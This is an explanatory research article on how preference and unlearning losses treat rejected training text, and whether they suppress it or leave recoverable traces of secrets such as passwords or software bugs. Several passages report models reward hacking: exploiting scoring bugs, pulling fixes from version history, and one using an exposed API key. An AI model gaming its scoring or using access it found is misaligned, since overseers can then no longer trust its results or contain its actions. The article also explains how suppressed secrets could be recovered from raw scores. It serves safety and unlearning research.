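# Training language models against sensitive text: whether preference losses remove it or leave traces

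## Why developers train models against text they do not want

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of writing, then spend months correcting it, partly by showing it text they do not want and adjusting it to make such text less likely. The unwanted text might be instructions for making a weapon, a private person's details, a password, or a trick for cheating on a test. Training against a text this way requires putting it in the training data, and researchers disagree about what the model retains of it afterwards.

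Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, describes a hypothetical case. A developer is training a powerful model by reinforcement learning, a method that scores the model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Through random exploration, the model finds a bug in the developer's own code and exploits it to get a higher score. The developer does not know how to patch the bug, so they train the model on a record of the episode, including the bug, with the lowest possible score. Roger's concern is that this training may stop the model from using the bug by storing the bug in the model. The model could then write the same bug into someone else's code, in a setting where the training does not suppress it. A user who can see the model's raw scores for each possible next word could also recover the bug by looking for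 abnormally low scores.

Roger called the worry "quite speculative" in a longer forum version, *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (2023). The first part of the scenario, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, has since become common. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, describes models exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code. The rate of such exploits has fallen in the newest models. The security startup Gray Swan measured 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

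Developers often have a better option than Roger's developer had, which is to close the loophole that lets a model cheat. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that its coding models looked up the official fix in a project's version history or copied finished code from a leftover build folder, so the developers deleted the history and the folders. But nobody can close every loophole in advance. Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that developers also penalise specific patterns of cheating during training, which reduces the cheating but does not end it.

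Unwanted text can reach the training data in two other ways. A developer may collect pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better of each pair, and one of the worse answers may contain a working password. This is a realistic accident now that models work with files and websites. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reported that a model under test at OpenAI found and used an exposed API key (a password for software). A developer may also hire people to attack the model with hostile requests, a practice called red-teaming. If one of them gets the model to explain how to make a poison, the developer trains against the explanation. Roger describes training on the worst failures as common practice, and those failures are the most likely to contain something sensitive.

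### Probabilities, gradient steps and the stages of training

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. After "The World Health Organization was founded in", a model might give 60% to "1948" and 5% to "1949", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains:

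$$p(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n) = p(w_1) \times p(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \cdots \times p(w_n \mid w_1 \cdots w_{n-1})$$

Here $w_1$ is the first token, $w_n$ is the last, and the vertical bar means "given". The model computes each of these probabilities from its weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights.

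Ordinary training lowers the loss, which for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A correct token given a probability of 60% has a loss of about 0.5, and one given 5% has a loss of about 3. A computer can calculate, for every weight at once, how steeply a small increase would raise or lower the loss. This list of slopes is the gradient. A gradient step moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which makes the training text a little more probable. Because the model uses the same weights for every text, a step on one sentence also shifts its predictions for others.

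Training can also lower the probability a model gives to a particular text, through a step called a negative update. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses the ordinary training step. Every version requires running the unwanted text through the model to find out which weights to change, and the text shapes the result just as it would in ordinary training.

Developers apply these steps in stages. Pretraining comes first and covers billions of examples or more from across the internet; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of text. Lambert shows what the stages contribute with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, answers George W. Bush, then continues with text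 about senators, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The pretrained model could already produce the fact, and the later stages mainly changed how the model delivers it.

Preference training is the later stage where negative updates are most common. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, people compare two answers to the same question, and training then raises the probability of the answer they prefer and lowers that of the other. The worse answer is called the rejected response. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and penalise the trained model for moving far from it. Some methods first turn the comparisons into a scoring system and run reinforcement learning on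 the scores. Others, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train on the pairs themselves. Reinforcement learning also produces negative updates, because it compares each attempt's score with the average. An attempt with the lowest possible reward falls below the average, so the update makes it less likely.

Developers also run negative updates on finished models, a practice called unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) call it impractical to remove dangerous knowledge by filtering the pretraining data and starting again, given the size of today's datasets. The developer instead picks a forget set, the data the model should lose, and a retain set, the data it should still perform well on, then trains the model against the forget set while preserving its performance on the retain set. The idea began with European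 privacy law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and later spread to copyright and safety.

### Text the model knew and text it had never seen

Much of the disagreement about negative updates comes from not distinguishing content the model already learned in pretraining (case A) from new content that it sees only as a negative example (case B).

The poison recipe is normally case A. Similar instructions are on the internet and were in the model's pretraining data, so the red-teamer only drew them out. Roger makes the same point about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks mostly draw out material the pretrained model could already have produced, so a successful one shows that a user got around the later training, and is poor evidence that this training taught the model anything harmful.

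The bug and the password are examples of case B. Nobody had published the bug. A password of eight random letters has about 209 billion possible values, and a model that has never seen it can only guess. Roger calls material like this negatively-reinforced text, meaning text that appears in training only where the model is pushed not to produce it. Negative knowledge is information that a model learns from such text. To find out whether negative knowledge exists, Roger trained a small model against random passwords, which no model could have known beforehand.

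In case A, training may fail to remove sensitive text the model has learned. In case B, the model does not know the text to begin with, which is what the developer wants, but training may teach it the text.

Real training data mixes cases A and B, and the source of a rejected response gives a clue to the proportions. An answer that the model generated from its own weights will mostly contain information it had already learned. As Lambert points out, preference datasets also include answers from other models. These can contain facts the trained model never learned. The record of a software task contains whatever the model read during the task, such as file contents, error messages and keys. Even one harmful answer can combine textbook chemistry (case A) with a single detail missing from the pretraining data (case B).

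Many experiments use a stand-in that fits neither case neatly. Researchers teach a model invented facts by ordinary fine-tuning, then try to make it forget them. Deeb and Roger did this with random names and birth years, and also tested real historical dates that their models had learned in pretraining. Researchers control the invented facts, but the model learns them from positive examples shortly before the unlearning. Deeb and Roger found that unlearning affects invented facts differently from pretrained ones, and they warn that results on invented facts can make an unlearning method look more robust than it is.

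### Suppression and removal

A model may stop producing a piece of information because of suppression, which leaves the information in the weights, or removal, which eliminates it from the weights so that no method can recover it.

Removing text from a trained model is hard because, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, nobody can locate a given training example among the weights and delete it. A developer can instead delete the example from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", and they judge methods that need less compute by how closely the result resembles the retrained model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim at this resemblance. They class gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO),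 a loss that keeps only the rejected half of DPO, as suppression of outputs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, also classes most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression and calls true forgetting in large language models an open challenge.

Retraining a model without certain documents has a weakness as a test of whether a secret has been removed, because the secret may also appear in documents that remain. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) describe a training set of coloured shapes from which a developer withdraws two circles and a star. A model retrained on the rest still recognises the two circles, because it saw many others, but fails on the star, because it saw few others. They call this result untraining and reserve "unlearning" for removing everything the model learned about circles. A developer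 could therefore withdraw one web page about the World Health Organization, fully meet the untraining standard, and still have a model that can give the organization's founding year, which it learned from many other pages.

Deeb and Roger's criterion applies to the information itself, wherever it came from. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Now imagine a second world in which it was 1949 and every document in the training data gave that year. A developer in each world trains a model and applies the same unlearning method. If the method has removed the information, the two sets of weights should not differ in any predictable way. They may differ through the randomness of training, but the difference must have nothing to do with the year. In symbols, with $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights after training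 and $U$ for the unlearning method, the condition is

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

The quantity $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A question with two equally likely answers carries one bit of uncertainty. If the mutual information is zero, an investigator with the weights and unlimited time to study them can answer such a question no better than a coin toss. Nothing computed from the weights, including the model's replies to every possible prompt, would help either.

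Deeb and Roger limit the definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone with a rough idea of what the organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and changing a model's memory of one fact will not alter that. But general knowledge does not help in choosing between 1948 and 1949.

Suppose negative updates reduce the probability of "1948" to almost zero, and the model now answers "1949" every time. A test that counts correct answers would record complete forgetting. But an investigator who knew how the developer had trained the model could infer the true year from the wrong one, so the full bit of information would remain. To meet the criterion for real removal, the model would have to be undecided between the two years. Roger's remark about abnormally low scores is the same point applied to a secret.

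In case B, the weights have no connection to the password before training, so the criterion already holds. A negative update calculated from the password makes the weights depend on it, if only slightly, so the criterion in its strict form no longer holds. It is still unclear how large the dependence is and whether anyone could use it. Researchers cannot measure mutual information across a whole model, so they rely on indirect checks, such as the relearning test, in which they fine-tune an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts to see whether the others return.

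### Three views

Supporters of training against unwanted text hold that negative updates, though flawed, make harmful output rarer with acceptable side effects. Others expect that a model trained never to produce a text may learn it in the process. A more cautious position is to keep the text out of training altogether. Roger advised AI laboratories to limit the sensitive information in their data, even in examples with the lowest reward, unless they could show that their models were very unlikely to learn from such examples in this way. The disagreement depends on whether a negative update leaves a trace, meaning any measurable sign of the text in the model's outputs, weights or activations (its internal signals as it reads), and whether later training can remove that trace.

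## What gradient ascent and preference losses do to a rejected text

Losses for negative updates differ in how strongly they keep lowering a text's probability once it is already low, and in how they treat text the model never learned.

### Gradient ascent

Write $p$ for the probability the model currently gives to the whole unwanted text. Ordinary training lowers the loss $-\log p$. Gradient ascent lowers the opposite quantity:

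$$L_{\text{GA}} = \log p, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{GA}} = \nabla \log p$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rationale for gradient ascent, which is that the model learned the text by lowering its loss, so raising the loss should roughly undo the learning. That makes sense for text from pretraining (case A). If the model has never seen the text (case B), there is no learning to undo, and the step is new training.

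A language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that gradient ascent pushes down the raw score of the unwanted token with a strength of $1 - p_t$, where $p_t$ is that token's probability. The push is 0.01 for a token at 99% and 0.99 for a token at 1%. So gradient ascent starts slowly on text the model has memorized, speeds up as the text becomes less likely, and never slows down again. The loss also has no minimum. It is about −4.6 for a token at 1% and −13.8 for a token at one in a million, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches zero.

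*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) writes the same gradient as the slope of the probability divided by the probability. As training suppresses the token, the divisor shrinks towards zero, but the slope shrinks in proportion, so the push levels off at 1 and the two accounts agree. A push of 1 is still a hundred times the push on a token at 99% probability, and it falls on tokens the model has already stopped producing.

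Gradient ascent's constant push does damage because the model uses the same weights for everything else. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. They tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns 200 invented author biographies, with twenty questions and answers each, and then has to forget some. When the model had to forget 1% of them, its resemblance to a model that had never seen those biographies peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell steeply. A developer can stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern for predicting when to do so. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the loss on text the model was supposed to keep rose into the hundreds within about ten steps.

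The usual remedy is a second loss that trains the model on the retain set or penalises it for changing its predictions there. For gradient ascent this is often not enough. Wang and colleagues added such a penalty and made two models forget 5% of the TOFU biographies. The benchmark's score for general ability fell to zero in both models, from 0.52 in one and 0.63 in the other.

### DPO and NPO

For DPO, keep $p$ for the current probability of the rejected response, and write $r$ for its probability under the reference model. Let $p_+$ and $r_+$ be the same two quantities for the preferred answer. For one pair, the loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced is

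$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_+}{r_+} - \beta \log\frac{p}{r}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses.

The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human choice. It assumes that every answer has a reward, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. DPO computes the reward from the language model as $\beta \log(p/r)$, which measures how much more or less likely the answer is than it was under the reference model. The loss is small when these rewards make the choice people made likely.

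The gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, W \left(\nabla \log p_+ - \nabla \log p\right), \qquad W = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p}{r} - \beta \log\frac{p_+}{r_+}\right)$$

The bracket contains ordinary training on the preferred answer and gradient ascent on the rejected one. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the bracket on its own strengthens the update to an answer whose probability is already low, as plain gradient ascent does. The weight $W$ counteracts this by shrinking as the gap between the two answers widens. It starts at one half because the model and its reference are identical at first. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

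DPO constrains only the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Raising the preferred response's probability can widen the gap only so far, because that probability cannot exceed 1, but the rejected response's log-probability can fall without limit. A very wide gap therefore has to come mostly from suppressing the rejected response.

In unlearning there is a text to forget and usually no preferred answer to go with it. Zhang and colleagues deleted the preferred half of DPO and rescaled the rest to get negative preference optimization, or NPO:

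$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{r}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Its gradient takes one application of the chain rule. Call $(p/r)^\beta$ by the name $u$. The gradient of $\log(1+u)$ is $\nabla u/(1+u)$, and $\nabla u$ equals $\beta u \nabla \log p$. The $\beta$ cancels the one in front, which leaves

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + r^{\beta}}\, \nabla \log p$$

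This is gradient ascent multiplied by a weight. At the start $p$ equals $r$, so the weight is 1 and NPO matches gradient ascent. As the text becomes much less likely than under the reference model, the weight falls towards zero and the updates shrink. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

The NPO loss cannot go below zero, but the text's probability keeps falling if nothing opposes it. It falls ever more slowly because the weight on the gradient shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple classifier's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. In a real model, Wang and colleagues measured an average weight that dropped rapidly from 1 towards 0 in a run of about 60 steps, with $\beta = 1$.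 This shrinking weight is the main reason NPO does better than gradient ascent on unlearning benchmarks.

### A sixteen-token password

A password of 16 tokens, each drawn at random from 26 possibilities as in Roger's experiment, helps illustrate the role of $\beta$. A model that knows the format but not the password gives each correct token a probability of 1/26, or 0.0385, and the whole password a probability of about 1 in $4 \times 10^{22}$. One nat is a factor of $e$, about 2.72, so the negative log probability at chance level is 3.26 nats per token and about 52 nats for the password.

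Roger trained with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. The preferred answers were other random passwords, which never repeated, so the model could not make them more likely than chance. The whole gap between preferred and rejected answers had to come from making the rejected password less likely. DPO's weight, as a share of its starting value, then follows the same curve as NPO's. The share is $2/(1+e^{\beta d})$ when the password is $d$ nats below its reference level.

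| Nats below the reference | Average probability per token | Push left at β = 0.1 | Push left at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0385 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.028 | 76% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.021 | 54% | 0.01% |
| 30 | 0.0059 | 9.5% | practically none |
| 50 | 0.0017 | 1.3% | practically none |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the push falls to about 1% of its starting strength only when the password is some 50 nats below the reference. Spread evenly, that is about 3 nats per token, which lowers the probability of each correct token from 0.0385 to about 0.0017. With $\beta = 1$, the push fades as much after 5 nats, when the correct tokens are still at 0.028 and barely differ in probability from the others. A smaller $\beta$ makes each nat count for less reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, 50 nats is a reward difference of 5, which in the Bradley–Terry model means a 99.3% chance of preferring the other password.

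In case B, this suppression gives the developer no practical benefit. Training lowers the probability of the password from 1 in $4 \times 10^{22}$ to roughly 1 in $2 \times 10^{44}$, but a model guessing at random would already never produce it in practice. Any information about the password that the negative update leaves in the weights is therefore purely a downside.

The percentages describe the gradient, and the size of the step can differ. Many of these experiments use AdamW, an optimizer that scales each step according to the size of recent gradients, and Zhang and colleagues note that this makes the overall scale of a loss largely irrelevant in practice. So the fading mainly determines how much the rejected text counts relative to everything else the model is training on at that moment.

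### Known text and unknown text get different pushes

Yin and colleagues give the push on one token as $1 - p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. At the first step of gradient ascent or NPO, a token predicted with 99% probability gets a push of 0.01, while a password token predicted with probability 1/26 gets 0.96. Both methods therefore start by pushing almost a hundred times harder on text the model has not learned.

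Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, criticise NPO on related grounds. NPO measures success by how far a text has fallen from its reference level, whatever that level was. A text the model barely knew gets the same starting weight as one it had memorised, and because the weight is close to 1 for everything in the early steps, NPO shares some of gradient ascent's early damage. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides by the length of the text, $n$ tokens:

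$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{n} \log p\right), \qquad \text{weight} = \frac{2p^{\beta/n}}{1 + p^{\beta/n}} \cdot \frac{1}{n}$$

Because $p^{1/n}$ is an average probability per token, SimNPO gives more weight to text that the model assigns a higher probability. Wang and colleagues take this further with weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's gradient by that token's probability raised to a power. They set the power to 5 when forgetting 1% or 5% of TOFU.

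For a 16-token text at the first training step, these formulas give the following pushes on a single token. The SimNPO row omits the division by length.

| Loss | Every token at 99% | Every token at 1/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| NPO, any β | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| SimNPO, β = 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Weighted gradient ascent, power 5 | 0.01 | 0.00000008 |

Weighted gradient ascent would have little effect on a password the model doesn't know, whereas NPO would start pushing against it at full strength. These losses were designed to forget known text with less damage, not for case B, but the choice among them could matter a great deal to a developer whose rejected data might contain a secret.

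Fan and colleagues ran one small test that comes close to this situation. They trained a GPT-2 model on sequences that moved among ten states, then made it forget two groups of sequences, one of which they had left out of the original training. When both methods did the same damage to the sequences the model was meant to keep, NPO produced a larger difference between the two groups than SimNPO. They warn that such a difference can mean the method suppresses the unfamiliar group too much or the familiar group too little.

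In larger models, NPO tends to stop too early on familiar text. Yin and colleagues applied fourteen unlearning methods to three sizes of Llama 3 and compared the results with models that had never trained on the forgotten biographies. At the position in each answer where the model was least certain, they compared the probability of the correct token with that of the most likely alternative. In 41 of 42 cases, the correct token was more likely relative to the alternative than in the model that had never seen the biographies. After NPO on the smallest model, it was typically about 13% as likely as the alternative, compared with about 2% in the comparison model. Yin and colleagues attribute this to training on the retain set, which shares much of its wording with the forgotten answers and keeps their probability up once NPO's push against them fades.

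NPO lowers the probability of a password the model didn't know below the level expected from a model that never encountered it. A text the model did know may still have a probability above that level after unlearning. In both cases, an investigator could in principle distinguish the model from one that never encountered the text.

### What the weights have to store

A model can lower the probability of one password and leave others alone only if its weights distinguish that password from the others. How much of the password the weights must hold depends on where in the text the model lowers the probability. The argument below is derived from the formulas, not from experiments.

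A model could learn to recognise a text without being able to reproduce it. DPO and NPO use only the probability of the whole text, which is the product of the token probabilities, so a large drop at a single token is enough to make the whole text improbable. For example, the model could recognise the first fifteen tokens of the password and give the sixteenth a probability near zero. The weights would then need some fingerprint of the first fifteen tokens and the identity of the sixteenth, which is about 4.7 of the password's 75 bits. Someone who already had the first fifteen tokens could find the last by looking for an abnormally low score, but someone without them would learn very little.

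Drops this large on one token do happen. A drop of 50 nats on a single password token would lower its probability to about $10^{-23}$, and Yin and colleagues measured token probabilities as low as $10^{-32}$ in their unlearned models. They also point out that in NPO all the tokens of a text share one weight, so once any token is deeply suppressed, the push to suppress the others shrinks sharply too.

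Suppressing the password at every position is more demanding, because the model must encode which token comes next in order to lower its probability. This is still recall, even though it makes the correct token less likely. If the 50 nats are spread evenly, the correct token at each position has a probability of 0.0017, while each of the other 25 has about 0.04. A user with access to the raw scores could start at the beginning, pick the lowest-scoring token each time, and recover the whole password in sixteen steps.

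The effect would be less clear-cut with real training data. Roger trained against 2,560 passwords, so about 98 began with each of the 26 tokens. Lowering the probability of a first token could not single out one password, and it would also lower the probability of preferred passwords that start with that token. Three tokens allow 17,576 different openings, so most rejected passwords have an opening that no other rejected password shares, and the model can target them individually from the fourth token on. A user with the raw scores would have to try all 17,576 openings and look for an unusual score after each, which a computer could do quickly.

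The drop in a password's probability is probably spread over somewhere between one token and all of them. At the first step every token gets the same push of 0.96, so the first update carries information about the whole string. The shared weight then fades once the probability of the whole string has fallen far enough, whichever tokens account for the fall. There is evidence that the drop is uneven for known text. In Yin and colleagues' fourteen unlearned versions of the smallest model, the average probability across all the tokens of a forgotten answer stayed between 0.29 and 0.83, while the probability at the least certain position was between 0.8% and 15%. Training had suppressed the informative tokens and left the easy ones, such as those the model could guess from grammar. A random password has no easy tokens, so this result does not show how training would distribute the drop across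 a password.

The same property is a weakness when the goal is to make a model forget something. Reproducing a text exactly requires a high probability at many positions, so *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) derives a limit on the chance of reproduction from the number of positions that training has suppressed. If the correct token has a probability of at most 10% at five positions, the chance of an exact copy is at most 1 in 100,000. But suppressing a few positions protects only against an exact copy from the start. A model that blocks the first step of a poison recipe may continue with the rest if a user supplies that step.

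Suppression can also add something to the model. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn during unlearning to suppress the target knowledge without erasing it. This fits the idea that the model still recognizes the text, since neurons that suppress a text must respond to it in some way.

Methods for more thorough forgetting could store more in case B. Wang and colleagues give each token its own NPO weight, so training continues to lower the probabilities of other tokens after one has been deeply suppressed. This improved forgetting in their tests on known text. With an unknown password, the same change would keep training going until the model had lowered the probability of every token it could identify, and this form of suppression requires recall.

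### Training on the rejected text or on the model's own samples

Everything so far assumes that the rejected text itself goes through the model being trained. That is true of DPO, whose gradient contains $\nabla \log p$ for the rejected response. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the preference pairs only to train a separate network, the reward model, which predicts the answer people prefer. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then runs reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores for answers that the language model writes itself. As Rafailov and colleagues write it, the aim is to maximise

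$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{model}}\left[\text{reward}(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{reference})$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ is an answer that the model has just written, and KL measures how far the model has moved from the reference. The rejected response does not appear. It has shaped the reward model, and it reaches the language model only through the scores.

*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason to expect PPO to reveal less about preference data than DPO does, and its attacks were more successful against models trained with DPO. If the password appears in a rejected response, DPO trains the model on it every time the pair comes up, whereas PPO does so only if the model writes it, which would take around $4 \times 10^{22}$ attempts at chance level. The reward model may well have learned something about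 the password, but it is separate from the model users talk to.

Roger chose DPO because RLHF would have needed much longer to memorise the passwords, but he expected a long enough RLHF run to give the same results, since Rafailov and colleagues had shown that DPO implicitly optimises the same objective. The shared objective is a weak basis for that prediction because it describes the best possible model for a given reward, and during training PPO can't learn from a password that the model never writes.

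Feng and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that DPO overfits more than PPO, meaning that it fits the particular pairs in its data too closely. They derive an upper limit on how far each method can fall short of the best possible model. DPO's limit contains an extra term because DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while PPO can keep generating new ones. But they leave out the penalty for moving away from the reference, and because they compare upper limits on error, DPO could in practice do better than its limit suggests.

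The source of the pairs also matters. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference model writes both answers and people compare them, so the model could already produce the rejected response, which is closer to case A. They add that developers will often want to reuse public preference datasets instead, in which case they recommend first fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers to bring the reference model closer to the data. This fine-tuning leaves out the rejected responses, so a fact that appears only in them is still new to the model when DPO begins.

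PPO offers no such protection when the model itself outputs the secret. In Roger's bug scenario, the model writes the exploit, so the text to suppress is among the samples that PPO trains on, and the update acts on it as directly as a DPO update would.

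## The case for training against harmful text

A developer can accept that negative updates are risky for passwords and still defend using them on harmful text in general, based on four premises. The model could already write most of the text it trains against. It learns to tell good answers from bad ones by training on bad examples. Current methods make unwanted text much rarer, with tolerable drawbacks. A model that has been exposed to some harmful material is also easier to control afterwards.

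### Most harmful text is already in the model

A poison recipe that a red-teamer draws out comes from the model's own weights, so training against it cannot add facts that the weights lack. Write $S$ for some fact about the world, $\theta$ for the weights, and $y$ for an answer the model writes to a prompt unrelated to $S$. Then

$$I(y; S \mid \theta) = 0$$

Someone who has the weights learns nothing more about $S$ from the answer, because the answer depends only on the prompt, the weights and chance. A training step calculated from the answer therefore adds no information about $S$ either. This follows from the definition of mutual information, so it holds for any model and any loss, as long as the model wrote the answer itself.

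The developer's verdict can still give the model new information. Telling a model that an answer was bad conveys at most one bit, which is negligible for a single recipe. But reinforcement learning delivers many verdicts, and Roger's bug gets into the model this way, because the model tries many things and learns from the scores which one works. A prompt can also add information. If the red-teamer supplies a step that the model did not know, the model may repeat it, and the developer then trains against text that is partly new to the model.

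Roger's point about jailbreaks supports the premise, though it doesn't show how common the exceptions are. It also suggests a check in which a developer scores each rejected response with the pretrained model and looks for stretches that the model predicts little better than chance. The check would flag plenty of harmless text, such as unusual names, but also a password.

The premise does not cover case B. The equation does not apply to a password that came from a file or from another model's answer, and all 75 bits of it may be new. Even if such text is rare, it is not protected by the rest of the data being harmless.

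### Learning from wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, compared what a model gains from wrong answers and from right ones. Their main test was ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions with multiple-choice answers. For "What can a flower become?", the right answer is "a fruit", and "a leaf" is one of the wrong ones. Starting from one pretrained model, Mistral-7B, they trained two versions. One learned from questions paired with their right answers, the other from questions paired with a randomly chosen wrong answer. Each version was a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. To answer a test question, they scored every option by

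$$\text{score} = \log L^{+} - \log L^{-}$$

where $L^{+}$ is the likelihood of the option under the version that learned right answers, and $L^{-}$ is its likelihood under the version that learned wrong ones. An option that merely sounds plausible does well under both versions, so the subtraction cancels much of its advantage.

The unmodified model got 60% of the questions right. Training on right answers alone raised this to 66%, and the two versions together reached 81%. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the sensible ending to a passage, the figures were 83%, 85% and 96%.

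Most of the gain came early and suddenly. Going from 64 wrong answers to 128, which took eight more training steps, raised accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of right answers raised it by less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret estimate that in this critical phase, between 64 and 256 examples, one more wrong answer could improve accuracy about ten times as much as one more right answer. They got a similar curve when they left out the right answers and compared the second version with the untouched model.

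Wrong options from the same question helped most, but even irrelevant text helped. Training on answers from another benchmark, such as "is playing the piano" in reply to a question about chemical compounds, raised accuracy to 70%, more than training on the right answers alone did. A few hundred wrong answers cannot contain the facts needed for 1,172 other questions. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the pretrained model already had the knowledge, and that the wrong answers helped it separate true statements from merely plausible ones. Their conclusion agrees with the first premise.

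However, the experiment did not train any model against wrong answers. Ordinary training made wrong answers more likely in the version that saw them, and the researchers did the subtraction only when they scored the options. They chose this design over DPO because it let them vary the number of right and wrong answers separately. The pair of versions cannot easily write text, so all the tests were multiple choice. A developer who copied the method for poison recipes would have to train a model to write them. DPO also compares an answer's likelihood under two models, so it may bring a similar benefit, but the tenfold figure does not apply to a loss that lowers probabilities.

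Research on DPO itself suggests that rejected answers play a smaller role. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), the quality of the preferred answers limits what DPO can achieve. When $\beta = 1$ and the reference model wrote the rejected answers, the optimal DPO model has the same distribution of answers as the preferred data. Once the preferred and rejected answers differ enough, making the rejected ones even worse may help little.

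Developers who want a model to tell good answers from bad ones therefore need plausible bad answers, but these results don't show that the harmful details must be real. A rejected answer containing an invented password should teach a model not to print passwords about as well as one containing a working password, although neither study tested this.

### Making unwanted text rarer

The third premise rests on measurements of what trained models write. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used NPO to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget half of the invented biographies in TOFU, which no earlier method had managed. They used a statistical test to compare the unlearned model's behaviour on the forgotten questions with that of a model that had never seen those biographies. They counted a p-value above 0.05, meaning no clear difference, as meaningful forgetting.

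With a retain loss at its default weight, NPO passed when the model had to forget 10%, 20% or 30% of the biographies. At 50% it failed, with a p-value of about 0.001, though this was still far better than any other method's. NPO passed at 50% once the researchers gave the retain loss five times the weight of the forgetting loss, and at 90% with twelve times the weight. The score for general ability stayed above 0.55 in both cases.

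The retain loss also improved the forgetting. When the model had to forget 10% of the data, raising the retain loss's weight from 0 to 2 brought the model closer to one that had never seen the biographies, but raising the weight to 5 undid some of the gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the usual phrasing of an author biography while NPO disrupts the particular facts. The result is a fluent biography with wrong details, which is what a model never trained on that author would write.

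Passing this test does not prove removal. The test covers only outputs, and it may miss differences. Yin and colleagues found differences when they compared single tokens. The biographies are also made of invented facts, the kind of test data that Deeb and Roger warned about.

#### Invented package names

Models that write code sometimes tell users to install software packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of these names and fill the package with malicious code, which people or coding agents may then install. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) applied NPO to this problem.

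The researchers asked a model for code, asked it which packages the code needed, and checked each name against a saved copy of PyPI, the public index of Python packages. They then trained the model on its own replies, using NPO on names that do not exist and ordinary training on names that do. They also used ordinary training on the surrounding tokens to keep the model's predictions for them stable. In an early version with no loss on those tokens, the model's coding ability fell badly and some of its replies never ended. The model trained on each batch of replies several times before writing new ones. It also reworded the prompts during training so that it would not just learn the right names for a few fixed requests.

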